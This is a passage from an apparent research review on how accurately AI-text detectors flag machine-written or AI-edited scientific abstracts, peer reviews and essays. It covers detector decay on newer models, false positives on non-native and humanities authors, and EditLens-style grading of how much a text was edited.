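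Without updates, a detector doesn't get steadily worse with age. One trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by each OpenAI model from GPT-5 onward, but another trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, released almost two years later.

Both collapses occurred again each time Nakajima and Mizuno changed the test. The table shows how many rewrites a detector caught after training only on output from the company's earlier models.

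| Version of the test | GPT-5 | Muse-Glimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, 1% false positive rate | 26.6% | 3.8% |
| False positive rate of 5% | 57.9% | 14.0% |
| False positive rate of 0.5% | 19.0% | 2.2% |
| Word-frequency detector instead of RoBERTa | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| Same prompts, only 500 abstracts | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| Prompt asking for "academic language", 500 abstracts | 5.8% | 15.3% |
| Prompt asking for clarity and coherence, 500 abstracts | 7.9% | 7.1% |

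A more lenient threshold helps surprisingly little. An editor who accepted five times as many false accusations would still miss 86% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Zero-shot detectors have no training examples to go out of date. Nakajima and Mizuno ran two of them, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, on the same abstracts, along with two older trained detectors, the GPT-2 Output Detector and RADAR. All four missed more than two-thirds of every model's rewrites. Binoculars did best, catching 30.3% of the rewrites by Llama 4 Maverick, but it caught none by GPT-5. Rewritten abstracts are harder to detect than abstracts a model writes from a title, so these figures don't measure the effect of newer models alone.

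A detector trained on a newer model can also miss text from older ones. Detectors trained on any of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno compared 104 pairs of models from the same company with different release dates. In 47 pairs, the detector trained on the older model caught fewer than half of the newer model's rewrites, and in 41, the detector trained on the newer model caught fewer than half of the older model's. A journal that retrains its detector only on the latest model may therefore stop catching authors who still use an older one.

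A model's generation affects detection more than the company that made it. A detector trained on text from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, which came out a few weeks later.

### Vocabulary distance

Language models differ in word choice and punctuation. Nakajima and Mizuno counted some of these differences in 80 rewrites, 40 each by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Llama used "we" less often than the original author in 28 of its rewrites, and GPT-5 did so in seven. GPT-5 added hyphens in 30 rewrites, and Llama did so in five. A detector trained on one model's text could plausibly fail on text from a model that writes differently.

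To test this idea on all 23 models, Nakajima and Mizuno used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. They pooled each model's rewrites and calculated each word's share of the total. For two models with word shares *P* and *Q*, let *M* be the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P* ÷ *M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q* ÷ *M*),

where each sum runs over all the words. The result is 0 if the two models use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common.

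Suppose two models can output only the words "show" and "reveal". Model A uses "show" 80% of the time and model B uses it 20% of the time, so the average is 50% for each word. The sum for A is 0.8 × log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.5), which is 0.54 − 0.26, or 0.28. The sum for B is the same, so the JSD is 0.28. If B used "show" 70% of the time instead, the JSD would be 0.01.

Across the 253 possible pairs of models, detection tended to be worse when the JSD was larger. For each pair, Nakajima and Mizuno tested the detector trained on each model on the other model's rewrites and averaged the two catch rates. The rank correlation between this average and the JSD was −0.85. The pairs aren't independent, because each model appears in 22 of them, so the team shuffled the models' names 10,000 times to check whether chance could explain the correlation. None of the shuffles produced one as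 strong. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their nearest predecessor.

This doesn't prove that the change in vocabulary caused the failures. When a company trains a new generation of models, sentence structure, tone and the order of ideas may change along with the words. The correlation remained at −0.80 after Nakajima and Mizuno adjusted for the time between releases, whether the two models came from the same company and differences in the length of the rewrites, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. A better test would change only a model's word choice and then check whether the detector still worked.

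The JSD may be a useful early warning even if it isn't the cause. Calculating it takes only samples of rewrites by the new and old models, without training a detector first. However, two collapses are too few to establish a cut-off above which editors should be concerned.

### Covering every model at once

A well-funded publisher could collect rewrites from each new model as it appears, then either run a separate detector for each model or train a single detector on all the rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated both approaches.

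Flagging any text that at least one of 23 detectors flags catches nearly all machine-written text, but it also flags about one human author in eight. The joint threshold that brings these false positives back down also misses more machine-written text.

The single, pooled detector trained on no more texts than each of the others, so its rewrites were spread over all 23 models.

| Screen | Human abstracts flagged | Median share of rewrites missed | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
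|---|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each with its own threshold | 11.9% | about 0% | 1.4% |
| 23 detectors with one joint threshold | 1.1% | 0.7% | 16.4% |
| One pooled detector | 0.8% | 2.8% | 33.8% |

The pooled detector seems the sensible choice for most models because it is simpler to run and rarely flags human writing as machine-written. It does poorly on Muse-Glimmer, probably because its training set included too few of that model's rewrites. The set's 3,164 rewrites average about 138 per model, whereas a detector trained on 3,164 Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed only 2.6% of that model's text.

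Adding more data didn't fix that, at least with the other training settings unchanged. When trained on every available rewrite, the pooled detector missed an average of 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, with a range of 10.7% to 74.7% depending on how the papers were split. Some of the detectors trained on these splits failed on most of the models whose rewrites they had trained on.

When they covered only the 22 earlier models, the side-by-side detectors missed 17.8% of rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, the newest model, while the pooled detector missed 57.5%. A good part of the side-by-side detectors' advantage probably comes from their much higher false positive rate, because a detector that flags more text overall also catches more text by unfamiliar models.

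### A commercial detector on the same abstracts

Most journals would buy a detector rather than train 23 of their own. Nakajima and Mizuno tested a commercial detector, Pangram 3.3.2, on rewrites of 400 papers by each of the 23 models. They counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human-written, so the label "AI-assisted" counted as a detection.

Pangram wrongly flagged one of the 5,000 human abstracts. Its miss rate varied by model, from 26 of 400 rewrites (6.5%) for GPT-5 to 319 of 400 (79.8%) for Muse-Glimmer, with no clear relation to the model's age. Pangram missed fewer rewrites by GPT-5 than by any of the other 22 models, although the detectors trained on GPT-5's predecessors had failed to detect its text. The company had nine months to collect GPT-5's output before releasing version 3.3.2 in May 2026, while Muse-Glimmer came out three months after that release.

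Muse-Glimmer may also be hard to detect because it changes the original abstract less. Nakajima and Mizuno measured how close each rewrite was in meaning to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. Rewrites by Muse-Glimmer and Qwen2.5 were closest, at 0.946 on average, and those by GPT-5 were furthest, at 0.899. This is at best a partial explanation, because the range is narrow and the scale measures meaning rather than wording.

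The result is hard to reconcile with the manufacturer's figures. For version 3.3, Masrour and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.02% on academic writing in English, the same as in the independent test. They also report that the detector missed 0.00% of 48,443 machine-written academic texts. They don't say which models wrote those texts or whether any started from a human draft. Some of the company's tests use held-out examples from the same datasets as the training texts, which is the easiest kind of test.

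When GPT-5.4 appeared in March 2026, Pangram generated 1,141 samples with it and flagged 1,135 of them, before training its detector on any of that model's output. So a detector can work well on a model it was not trained on. But those samples came from Pangram's own prompts, while the PNAS rewrites started from a scientist's abstract and kept most of its content. The PNAS test is more relevant to editors because it more closely matches what authors do with a finished draft.

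Pangram 4 has since replaced version 3.3.2. In the company's own tests, it flagged 0.0041% of human texts and missed 0.34% of machine-written ones (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 4 Technical Report*).

Outside tests of the new version show worse results. For *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) took arXiv papers from before ChatGPT and removed one paragraph or one mathematical proof from each. They gave a language model the rest of the paper and asked it to write the missing passage in the same style. The table shows what share of the passages written by five leading commercial models each detector caught, first when given the LaTeX source (the code from which authors typeset a paper) and then when given text extracted from the PDF.

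| Detector | Prose, LaTeX | Proofs, LaTeX | Prose, PDF text | Proofs, PDF text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 58% | 13% | not tested | not tested |
| Pangram 4 | 80% | 36% | 69% | 32% |
| Pangram 4, threshold reset for 0.1% false positives | 91% | 88% | 87% | 66% |
| Detectors that Huang and colleagues trained on such passages | 96% | 94% | 92% | 88% |

Pangram 4 is clearly better than the version it replaced, but it still missed about three in ten machine-written passages of ordinary prose from a PDF. Much of the loss comes from Pangram's threshold. It caught many more passages when Huang and colleagues applied their own threshold to its scores, so the scores often contained enough information to identify passages that Pangram had mislabelled. Their threshold is based on only 3,000 human passages, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to three passages and is a rough figure.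 Their own detectors also have an advantage because they were trained on passages made in the same way as the test passages.

A second test is more favourable to Pangram. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, ran Pangram 4.1 on 24 public collections of peer reviews, essays, news, fiction and academic writing. It caught about 97% of the texts that a model had written from its own ideas and flagged none of 9,687 human documents in English. One member of the team works at Pangram. Pangram's score excludes texts that present human ideas in a machine's prose, a category that includes rewritten abstracts like those from PNAS. Pangram and the collections use different standards for how much editing makes a text machine-written, so any score for this category would have been hard to interpret. The 97% therefore doesn't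 show whether the new version has fixed the problem that Nakajima and Mizuno found.

### Other fields, sources and languages

The proofs in the SnapJudge test show how much the field can matter. Writers have less freedom in a proof than in an introduction, and extracting text from a PDF garbles the formulas. Glickenhaus and colleagues excluded mathematical prompts from their evaluation of Pangram 4, so its published error rates are weak evidence of how well it works on a paper full of equations.

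Yet the proofs do contain enough evidence for a classifier to detect machine writing. Huang and colleagues trained a detector on images of the printed passages so that it could use the layout of the formulas. It caught 92% of the machine-written proofs at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 88% for their detector that used extracted text. The form of the input and the lack of mathematical training examples had made detection difficult, at least for passages that a model wrote in full.

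Smaller differences between fields also matter. Pangram 3.3.2 missed 45.2% of the PNAS rewrites in health but only 26.5% of those in the social sciences, with the physical sciences (31.4%) and the life sciences (33.4%) in between. The health figure is the least certain because it comes from only 40 papers, each with 23 rewrites.

Before ChatGPT's release, Rodriguez, Hay and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Domain Detection of GPT-2-Generated Technical Text*, tested whether a detector trained on fake physics abstracts would work on fake biomedical ones. They adapted one copy of GPT-2 to mostly biomedical abstracts and used it to generate the fake texts that the detector had to identify. Other copies, adapted to a different collection of papers in physics or biomedicine, generated the detector's training texts.

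The best detector trained on biomedical text was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, when its training included no examples from the language model that generated the fake papers. The detector became unreliable even though the test papers were from nearly the same field as its training papers, because they came from a different collection and the language model sampled words with a different degree of randomness.

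A small number of labelled examples greatly improved accuracy. After a second round of training on 100 abstracts labelled as human-written or machine-written, a detector first trained on 1,000 biomedical texts was right 89% of the time, and one first trained on 1,000 physics texts was right 84% of the time. When Rodriguez and colleagues began by training RoBERTa further on scientific writing, 100 labelled examples were enough to reach 91% with biomedical training texts, and 500 were enough to reach it with physics texts.

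Adding more text from the wrong field eventually lowered accuracy. With 10,000 physics texts instead of 1,000, accuracy after the same 100 examples fell from 84% to 62%, below the 68% from the 100 examples alone. These figures are still useful as a rough guide, although they come from a long-obsolete generator and measure accuracy on an even mix of human and machine text, not the catch rate at a low false positive rate.

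Rosati (2022), in *SynSciPass*, found a similar failure when a detector was tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. A detector trained on DAGPap22, Elsevier's competition dataset, had an F1 of 0.996 on that dataset but only 0.314 on Rosati's own collection of passages by text generators, paraphrasing tools and translation programs. A detector trained on Rosati's collection scored 0.986 on that collection's test set and 0.813 on DAGPap22.

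When the training data contained no text by BLOOM, a large open model of the time, the detector's F1 on BLOOM's passages fell from 0.963 to 0.280. Leaving out a version of GPT-2 adapted to arXiv papers had no effect on the detector's score for that version, presumably because other versions of GPT-2 remained in the training data. The PNAS experiment also found, on a larger scale, that a detector can often recognize text from a model it wasn't trained on if its training data includes a closely related model, but not otherwise.

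Rosati then tested the detectors on machine-translated text. Many scientists write in their own language and use a translation program, and wrongly flagging their work would be particularly unfair. Rosati took 1,000 English passages from SciELO, a library of journals mostly from Latin America, and used Google Translate to produce 1,000 more from the matching Spanish text. The detector trained on SynSciPass scored higher, with an F1 of 0.656, compared with 0.520 for the one trained on DAGPap22.

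Rosati's precision and recall figures imply that the first detector flagged about 55% of the human-written English passages and the second about 94%. The second detector caught nearly all the translations only because it flagged nearly everything. A program that flags every text would have scored 0.667 on this test. Both detectors had almost perfect scores on familiar data, but a journal that relied on those scores and used either one on Latin American submissions would have accused most of its authors of submitting machine-written text.

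Nakajima and Mizuno avoided this problem by calibrating their detectors on abstracts from the same journal. An editor who uses a threshold from another journal doesn't have that protection.

Even the ranking of detectors can change with the source of the text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared Binoculars with the research detector that Pangram built on a Llama model. Pangram's detector had fewer false positives on government and university web pages, while Binoculars had fewer on commercial ones. Binoculars caught only 15.1% of machine-written texts in languages other than English. The commercial Pangram 4 and the research detector made errors too similar for the two to count as independent, so an editor who wants a second opinion should use a detector from a different company.

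### Testing and retraining with each release

Nakajima and Mizuno recommend retesting a detector whenever a new language model comes out, and testing it on old models as well. A benchmark called EvoBench helps with this. It contains text by successive versions of the same model families, so builders can see how a detector's accuracy changes from one release to the next. Its results confirm that detectors can lose accuracy within a single family.

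EvoBench has limitations as a guide to screening papers. Its trained detectors learn from the earliest version in each family of language models and get no updates, so the benchmark can't show how well updating them works. Its contents are also ageing. *WaveDetect* (2026), a paper on a newer detector, lists the model versions it used from EvoBench, and none of those with a date in its name is later than November 2024. The texts it used are news, stories and biomedical writing from PubMed, so only one of the three subjects is scientific. A journal would do better to build its own small test by having each new model rewrite a few hundred of the journal's old abstracts.

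Those rewrites can also serve as training data. In the PNAS experiment with only 500 abstracts, detectors trained on Meta's earlier models caught 2.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A detector trained on 396 Muse-Glimmer rewrites and the matching human abstracts caught 84.6%, and training on eight times as many examples raised that to 97.4%. So a few hundred examples restore most of the detection rate lost on a new model, provided that the detector has to learn only that model. Rodriguez and colleagues found much the same with GPT-2.

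Adding the new model to a detector that must still recognize 22 others is harder, as the pooled detector showed. Researchers have proposed several ways to do it without training from scratch. Some methods add each new generator as another class, some transfer what the detector has learned with light retraining, and others adjust the detector while it classifies new texts. One study of the last kind tested sentences from rewritten arXiv abstracts and found that detectors transferred better between language models whose texts had similar internal representations, which fits the pattern in the JSD.

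These methods make a detector easier to update, but a journal still has to know when to update it. A journal that retrained its detector whenever a new model came out would have done so for 20 models in the PNAS study, although the old detector already handled 18 of them fairly well. If it had waited for complaints instead, it would have learned too late that the detector did poorly on Muse-Glimmer, since authors whose machine-written text gets through have no reason to complain.

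## Testing on human authors, with and without AI editing

A detector can also wrongly flag a paper that its author wrote without AI help. To see how often this happens, Karr and colleagues compared 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT, with 336 from 2023 to 2025. The abstracts were in English, came from OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, and covered chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They ran all 642 through Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero, with a threshold of 0.50.

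Neither detector flagged any of the older abstracts. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the recent ones and GPTZero 8.9%, with large differences between fields.

| Field | Abstracts, 2023–2025 | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 95 | 2 (2.1%) | 1 (1.1%) |
| Computer science | 83 | 8 (9.6%) | 5 (6.0%) |
| Political science | 79 | 19 (24.1%) | 12 (15.2%) |
| Theology | 79 | 21 (26.6%) | 12 (15.2%) |

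Nobody knows which of the recent authors used a language model, though some surely did, so these flags are not confirmed errors. The detectors flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which suggests that they don't simply mistake theological prose for machine writing. The highest false positive rate compatible with that result, about 4%, would account for only three of Pangram's 21 flags in theology.

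So something probably changed between the two periods, and AI use is the obvious candidate. But human authors may also have picked up phrases from chatbots, and the detectors may have had an unfair advantage on the old abstracts. If some of those abstracts were in the detectors' training data, the test partly measured memorization, which would not help the detectors classify new human-written abstracts correctly.

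Karr and colleagues also found that abstracts with more words of at least ten letters, or more words from a standard list of academic vocabulary, tended to score higher (rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.35), while those with more numbers and symbols tended to score lower. This fits the gap between theology and chemistry, but they pooled the original abstracts with versions that a language model had rewritten. If the model used more long words than the human authors did, the same correlation would appear even if long words never caused a human-written abstract to be flagged.

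The detectors are somewhat more sensitive outside the sciences. After a language model reworded the recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 92.4% of those in theology and 73.7% of those in chemistry. That difference is much too small to explain the gap on the original abstracts, where it flagged 26.6% in theology and 2.1% in chemistry. Theologians therefore either used AI more than chemists did or were falsely flagged more often.

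### Texts that the detectors have not seen

Testing a classifier on unpublished texts avoids the problem that it may have been trained on them. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, had access to 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each contained about five essays of 250 to 500 words. Three of the six rounds closed before ChatGPT could have had much effect, although the 2022 deadline was one day after its release.

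The table shows how many essays from those three rounds each detector flagged, and how many applicants had at least one flagged essay.

| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged (2020, 2021, 2022) | Applicants flagged (2020, 2021, 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram, "AI" | 0.0%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.5% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "Mixed" | 1.4%, 1.6%, 2.8% | 6.3%, 7.2%, 11.9% |
| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.3% | 0.7%, 0.5%, 1.4% |
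| GPTZero, "AI" or "Mixed", any confidence | 1.4%, 1.0%, 1.6% | 6.4%, 4.7%, 6.8% |

Both detectors' "AI" labels are reliable on the applicants' essays, so their low false positive rates on published text, such as Pangram's on the PNAS abstracts, are not just a result of training on that text. The "Mixed" label is much less reliable. An admissions office that treated Pangram's "Mixed" label as proof of AI use would have accused about one in eight applicants in 2022. The rates per applicant are higher than the rates per essay because each applicant submitted several essays.

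These results also depended on removing headers, essay questions and leftover formatting codes before the final run. This changed the labels of 1,015 essays across the six years, 865 of which had been labeled AI. An editor who pastes in a manuscript with its submission form attached could cause the same error.

A low error rate for one detector is weak evidence about another's, even if both come from the same company. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period in which machine-written pages should have been rare, and it flagged two. Pangram's research detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages, and Pangram 4 found no AI writing in any of those.

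Free detection websites can be much worse. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested three that appeared near the top of a Google search, using 72 journal abstracts published by 2021. GPTZero flagged none, ZeroGPT flagged 12 and DetectGPT flagged 23. In total, 32 of the 72 abstracts, or 44%, were flagged by at least one tool. An editor who tries several tools and trusts any flag will therefore accuse many innocent authors.

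### Authors writing in a second language

The best-known criticism of detectors is that they mistake the English of non-native speakers for machine writing. It goes back to a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that the detectors labelled a large proportion of these essays as machine-written but rarely mislabelled native speakers' texts. Nearly all the TOEFL essays were flagged by at least one detector.

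The usual explanation is that people with a limited vocabulary tend to choose common words and constructions, so their text is predictable and has low perplexity. This explanation applies directly to zero-shot detectors.

Even for zero-shot detectors, the bias may depend on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) repeated the measurement in Czech and found that essays by non-native speakers were less predictable on average than those by native speakers. A detector that relied on predictability alone should then wrongly flag native speakers of Czech more often than non-native speakers.

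Trained detectors are not designed to flag predictable text, but they can learn a similar bias from their training data. The seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested included a trained one, the GPT-2 Output Detector. Rosati's trained detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the human-written passages from mostly Latin American journals. Both cases involve old detectors with narrow training data, so they are weak evidence about the products publishers buy now.

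Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities, replied to Liang and colleagues with its own figures. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the company found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words, which is below its recommended minimum. This offers little reassurance about screening abstracts, because the abstracts and rewrites in the study by Karr and colleagues averaged 180 words. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* also raises the possibility that detectors misjudge autistic writers, but the evidence so far is anecdotal.

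The most recent evidence on commercial detectors is more favourable. Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants, or for applicants who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS English tests. However, they don't give rates for each group, and there were so few false flags in total that only a fairly large difference would have been detectable. Applicants to a competitive American programme probably also write better English than many scientific authors.

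Pratama tested 72 scholarly abstracts and found a difference between two groups of authors only after AI editing. Half the abstracts came from authors at institutions in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, and half from authors in countries where English is neither an official language nor widely spoken. GPTZero flagged no original in either group, although with 36 abstracts in each, the true rate of flagging could still be as high as 8%.

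ChatGPT and Gemini then improved the clarity and readability of every abstract. GPTZero labelled 25% of the edited abstracts by the non-native group and 11% of those by the native group as entirely AI-written. The other two tools showed no significant difference.

Pratama concludes that GPTZero is biased against non-native authors. But the chatbots may have changed the non-native authors' abstracts more, in which case the higher scores would correctly reflect more machine wording. Pratama did not measure how much each abstract had changed. The samples are also small (18 abstracts against 8), and an institution's country is a rough guide to an author's first language, since a Chinese chemist working in Ohio would count as a native speaker.

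Even an unbiased detector would flag non-native authors more often, because they use language models more. In the 2025 admissions round, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic applicants. How a detector treats human-written text that a model has edited therefore matters most for these authors.

### Two experiments on edited text

Karr and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to produce three new versions of each of their 642 abstracts. For the first, they gave Gemini only the abstract and asked it to make at least some changes so that the text would "sound better and more human-like". For the second, they gave it the same instruction and added the full article as background. For the third, they gave it only the article and asked it to write a new abstract. The table shows how many of each version the detectors flagged.

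| What Gemini received | Pangram, 2013–2015 | Pangram, 2023–2025 | GPTZero, 2013–2015 | GPTZero, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract only | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Abstract and article | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| Article only | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

The first row matters most to authors who ask a chatbot to improve a finished abstract. Pangram flagged most of the rewritten abstracts. The higher rate for recent abstracts may be partly due to AI text already in the originals. If the 15% that Pangram had flagged before the rewriting stayed flagged, and the rest were flagged at the same rate as the older ones, the total would be about 70%, which is still ten percentage points below the observed rate.

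Saha and colleagues got a very different result with peer reviews. They started with 3,499 human-written reviews of papers submitted to computer science conferences between 2013 and 2017, then had language models produce several kinds of review for the same papers. For some, the model had only the paper and the conference's guidelines. For others, it expanded a list of key points taken from a human review. For the polished reviews, it improved the grammar, flow and clarity of a complete human review.

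The team prompted the model to polish each review while preserving its structure, meaning and technical content. They did not give the model the paper, and they discarded any polished review that was more than 25% longer than the original. For the harder part of the test, they used five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at least four prompts for each kind of review.

Pangram labelled 3.1% of these polished reviews as "AI", and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. The team read the flagged reviews and found that the models had not added new technical content. The reviews were short, at about 350 words, and most fit in a single Pangram window, so these rates can't be applied directly to a full paper.

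### Why 3% and 64% can both be right

The two studies used different rules for counting a text as flagged. Pangram and GPTZero sort reviews into "AI", "Mixed" and "Human". Saha and colleagues counted a polished review as flagged only if it was labelled "AI", to give reviewers the benefit of the doubt. Karr and colleagues used the detectors' numerical scores and counted any text that scored 0.50 or higher.

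The counting rule makes a large difference for GPTZero, which labelled 10.5% of the polished reviews "Human" and about 86% "Mixed". Counting "Mixed" reviews as flagged too would raise its rate from 3.4% to 89.5%. Pangram labelled 74.7% "Human", and its rate would rise from 3.1% to 25.3%. That is still far below the 64% of older abstracts that Pangram flagged, so the rest of the gap must have other causes.

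The difference in prompts probably matters most. Saha and colleagues asked for better grammar and flow with the content unchanged, while Karr and colleagues asked for a rewrite that sounds better, which a model can produce by replacing most of the sentences. Saha and colleagues also tried looser polishing prompts, which left out the instruction to preserve content, attached the paper or allowed a generous word limit. With these prompts, Pangram labelled around 20% of the reviews "AI", up from about 3%.

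With the looser prompts, the models often added opinions that the reviewer had not expressed. In one example, a reviewer had praised an idea, asked a question about the training procedure and suggested an application. The polished version added a request for more detailed ablation studies, experiments that remove parts of a method one at a time. A reviewer who submitted that version would be submitting a criticism they had not made. Some of Pangram's flags on polished reviews therefore point to a real problem, though the reviewer may have meant to follow the rules.

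The detector's results also depend on which language model edited the text. Pangram labelled 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 as "AI", compared with 5.3% of those polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen-3-30B. In Pratama's study, GPTZero also gave much higher scores to abstracts edited by Gemini than to those edited by ChatGPT. Karr and colleagues used only a Gemini model, so their rates might have been lower with GPT-5.

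Finally, an abstract is short and formal, while a review may contain lists of typos and remarks to the authors that leave a model little to change. Nobody seems to have run the same prompt on both, so we can't say how much of the gap this difference explains.

Saha and colleagues also tested lighter and less common kinds of help:

- They accepted every suggestion from the proofreading tool of Grammarly, a writing assistant, in 100 reviews. Pangram labelled 89 "Human", 11 "Mixed" and none "AI".
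- They translated reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back into English, with a different program for each direction, to imitate a reviewer who writes in another language. Pangram labelled at least 1% "AI" in every combination.
- They added personal style instructions to the polishing prompt, such as using British English and short sentences. Pangram labelled 2.4% "AI".

Correcting grammar with a conventional tool therefore seems fairly safe for authors, but asking a chatbot to improve the prose is risky, and the outcome depends on the prompt and the model.

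### Why two labels fail on mixed text

*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a person and a model can both contribute to a text. If a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, every word has a single author, and a detector can try to find the boundary. If a model rewords a person's paragraph, there is no such boundary. Even when the model replaces every word with a synonym, the ideas and their order are still the person's, so neither "human" nor "machine" is a correct label for any sentence.

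A detector with two labels has to classify AI-edited text as either human or machine-written, and its training pushes its scores towards the extremes. Thai and colleagues ran an earlier, two-label version of Pangram on texts that language models had polished to different degrees, and nearly all of them scored close to 0 or 1. An editor therefore can't set a threshold that allows light polishing but forbids heavy rewriting.

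Adding a "mixed" label helps only a little, because the label covers both a text in which a model corrected three commas and one it rewrote completely. In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues argue that it also groups human texts polished by a model with machine texts disguised to look human, though most policies would treat the two very differently. They use four classes, which separate the creator of a text from its editor.

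### How EditLens grades the amount of editing

Three of the four people who developed EditLens, the method behind Pangram's detector since version 3, work at that company.

To train EditLens, Thai and colleagues took human texts and had language models edit them using 303 different prompts, from "Fix any mistakes" to "Rewrite all of this". They then measured how far each edited text had moved from its original. One of their two measures uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The distance *d* is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, so it is 0 for identical texts. The score that the detector should learn to predict is

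target = (*d* − 0.03) ÷ (0.15 − 0.03),

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. A distance of 0.06 gives a target of 0.25, and a distance of 0.09 gives 0.5. The team judged by inspection that changes below 0.03 were too small to matter. They chose 0.15 because it best separated the heaviest edits from texts that a model had written from scratch.

The other measure counts how many phrases in the edited text have a close match in the original. Three people experienced with AI writing compared pairs of edited texts and judged which contained more AI editing. Their agreement with either measure was about 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the measures capture much but not all of what people notice.

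In use, an editor has only the edited text and not the author's draft, so the detector must use the traces that editing leaves to estimate the distance between the two. For example, *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" was 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times.

The best version of EditLens estimates the probability that a text belongs to each of four bands of editing, then averages the bands' midpoints, weighted by those probabilities. The midpoints are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the probabilities are 10%, 60%, 20% and 10%, the score is 0.45.

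Two cut-offs turn the score into three labels. The table compares the F1 scores for each label with those of other detectors on the same test.

| Detector | Human | AI-edited | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 0.904 | 0.868 | 0.941 |
| GPTZero | 0.773 | 0.509 | 0.898 |
| Pangram, two-label version | 0.764 | 0.432 | 0.890 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.251 | 0.610 | 0.844 |
| Binoculars | 0.547 | 0.374 | 0.584 |

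EditLens is clearly the best at recognising edited text, though it had an advantage because it was trained on the same kinds of text as those in the test, edited by the same models. The average of its three F1 scores fell from 0.904 to 0.866 on emails and to 0.850 on text by Llama 3.3, neither of which was in its training data.

Other tests suggest that the score follows machine editing. When AI edited a human text five times in a row, the score rose on average with each edit. A single AI edit raised the score of a human text by 0.38 but hardly changed the score of a machine-written one. When human experts edited machine-written text, the score fell in 89% of cases. Among the standard commands in Grammarly's AI assistant, "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest.

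Still, EditLens mislabelled about one text in ten. It almost never confused fully human texts with fully machine-written ones, so nearly all its errors involved edited texts. The team chose the cut-offs to maximise F1, without trying to keep false accusations rare. Neither the training nor the test data included scientific papers.

A single score also doesn't show where the editing took place. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word, then calculates an overall score by multiplying the share of the text that was edited by the intensity of the editing. A paper in which a model heavily rewrote a fifth of the text (0.2 × 0.8) gets the same overall score, 0.16, as one in which it lightly edited four fifths (0.8 × 0.2). An editor might object to a rewritten results section but not to light polishing throughout. MixDetect's overall scores correlate closely with those of EditLens (0.91 to 0.94), so the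 word-level scores add detail without contradicting EditLens.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*. They argue that the degree of AI involvement depends on how someone wrote a text, which a similarity score cannot recover. Their own four classes are defined by what the model was asked to do: nothing, edit the surface, reorganise the text, or write it from a short beginning. These classes are closer to how policies are worded, but their detector also works only from the finished text, so it faces the same difficulty in practice.

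Pangram, a commercial detector, still has to get much better at grading how much AI contributed to a text. Karr and colleagues and Saha and colleagues both tested versions of it that use the EditLens method. Of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 that Gemini reworded, all with the same model and prompt, at least a quarter got the maximum score of 1 and another quarter scored 0.14 or less. Of the reviews that a model had expanded from a person's key points, Pangram labelled 92.6% "AI" and only 5.8% "Mixed". Those reviews were about four times as long as the key points, so most of the wording was the model's, but the main judgements came from a human reviewer.

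### Two readings of the same flag

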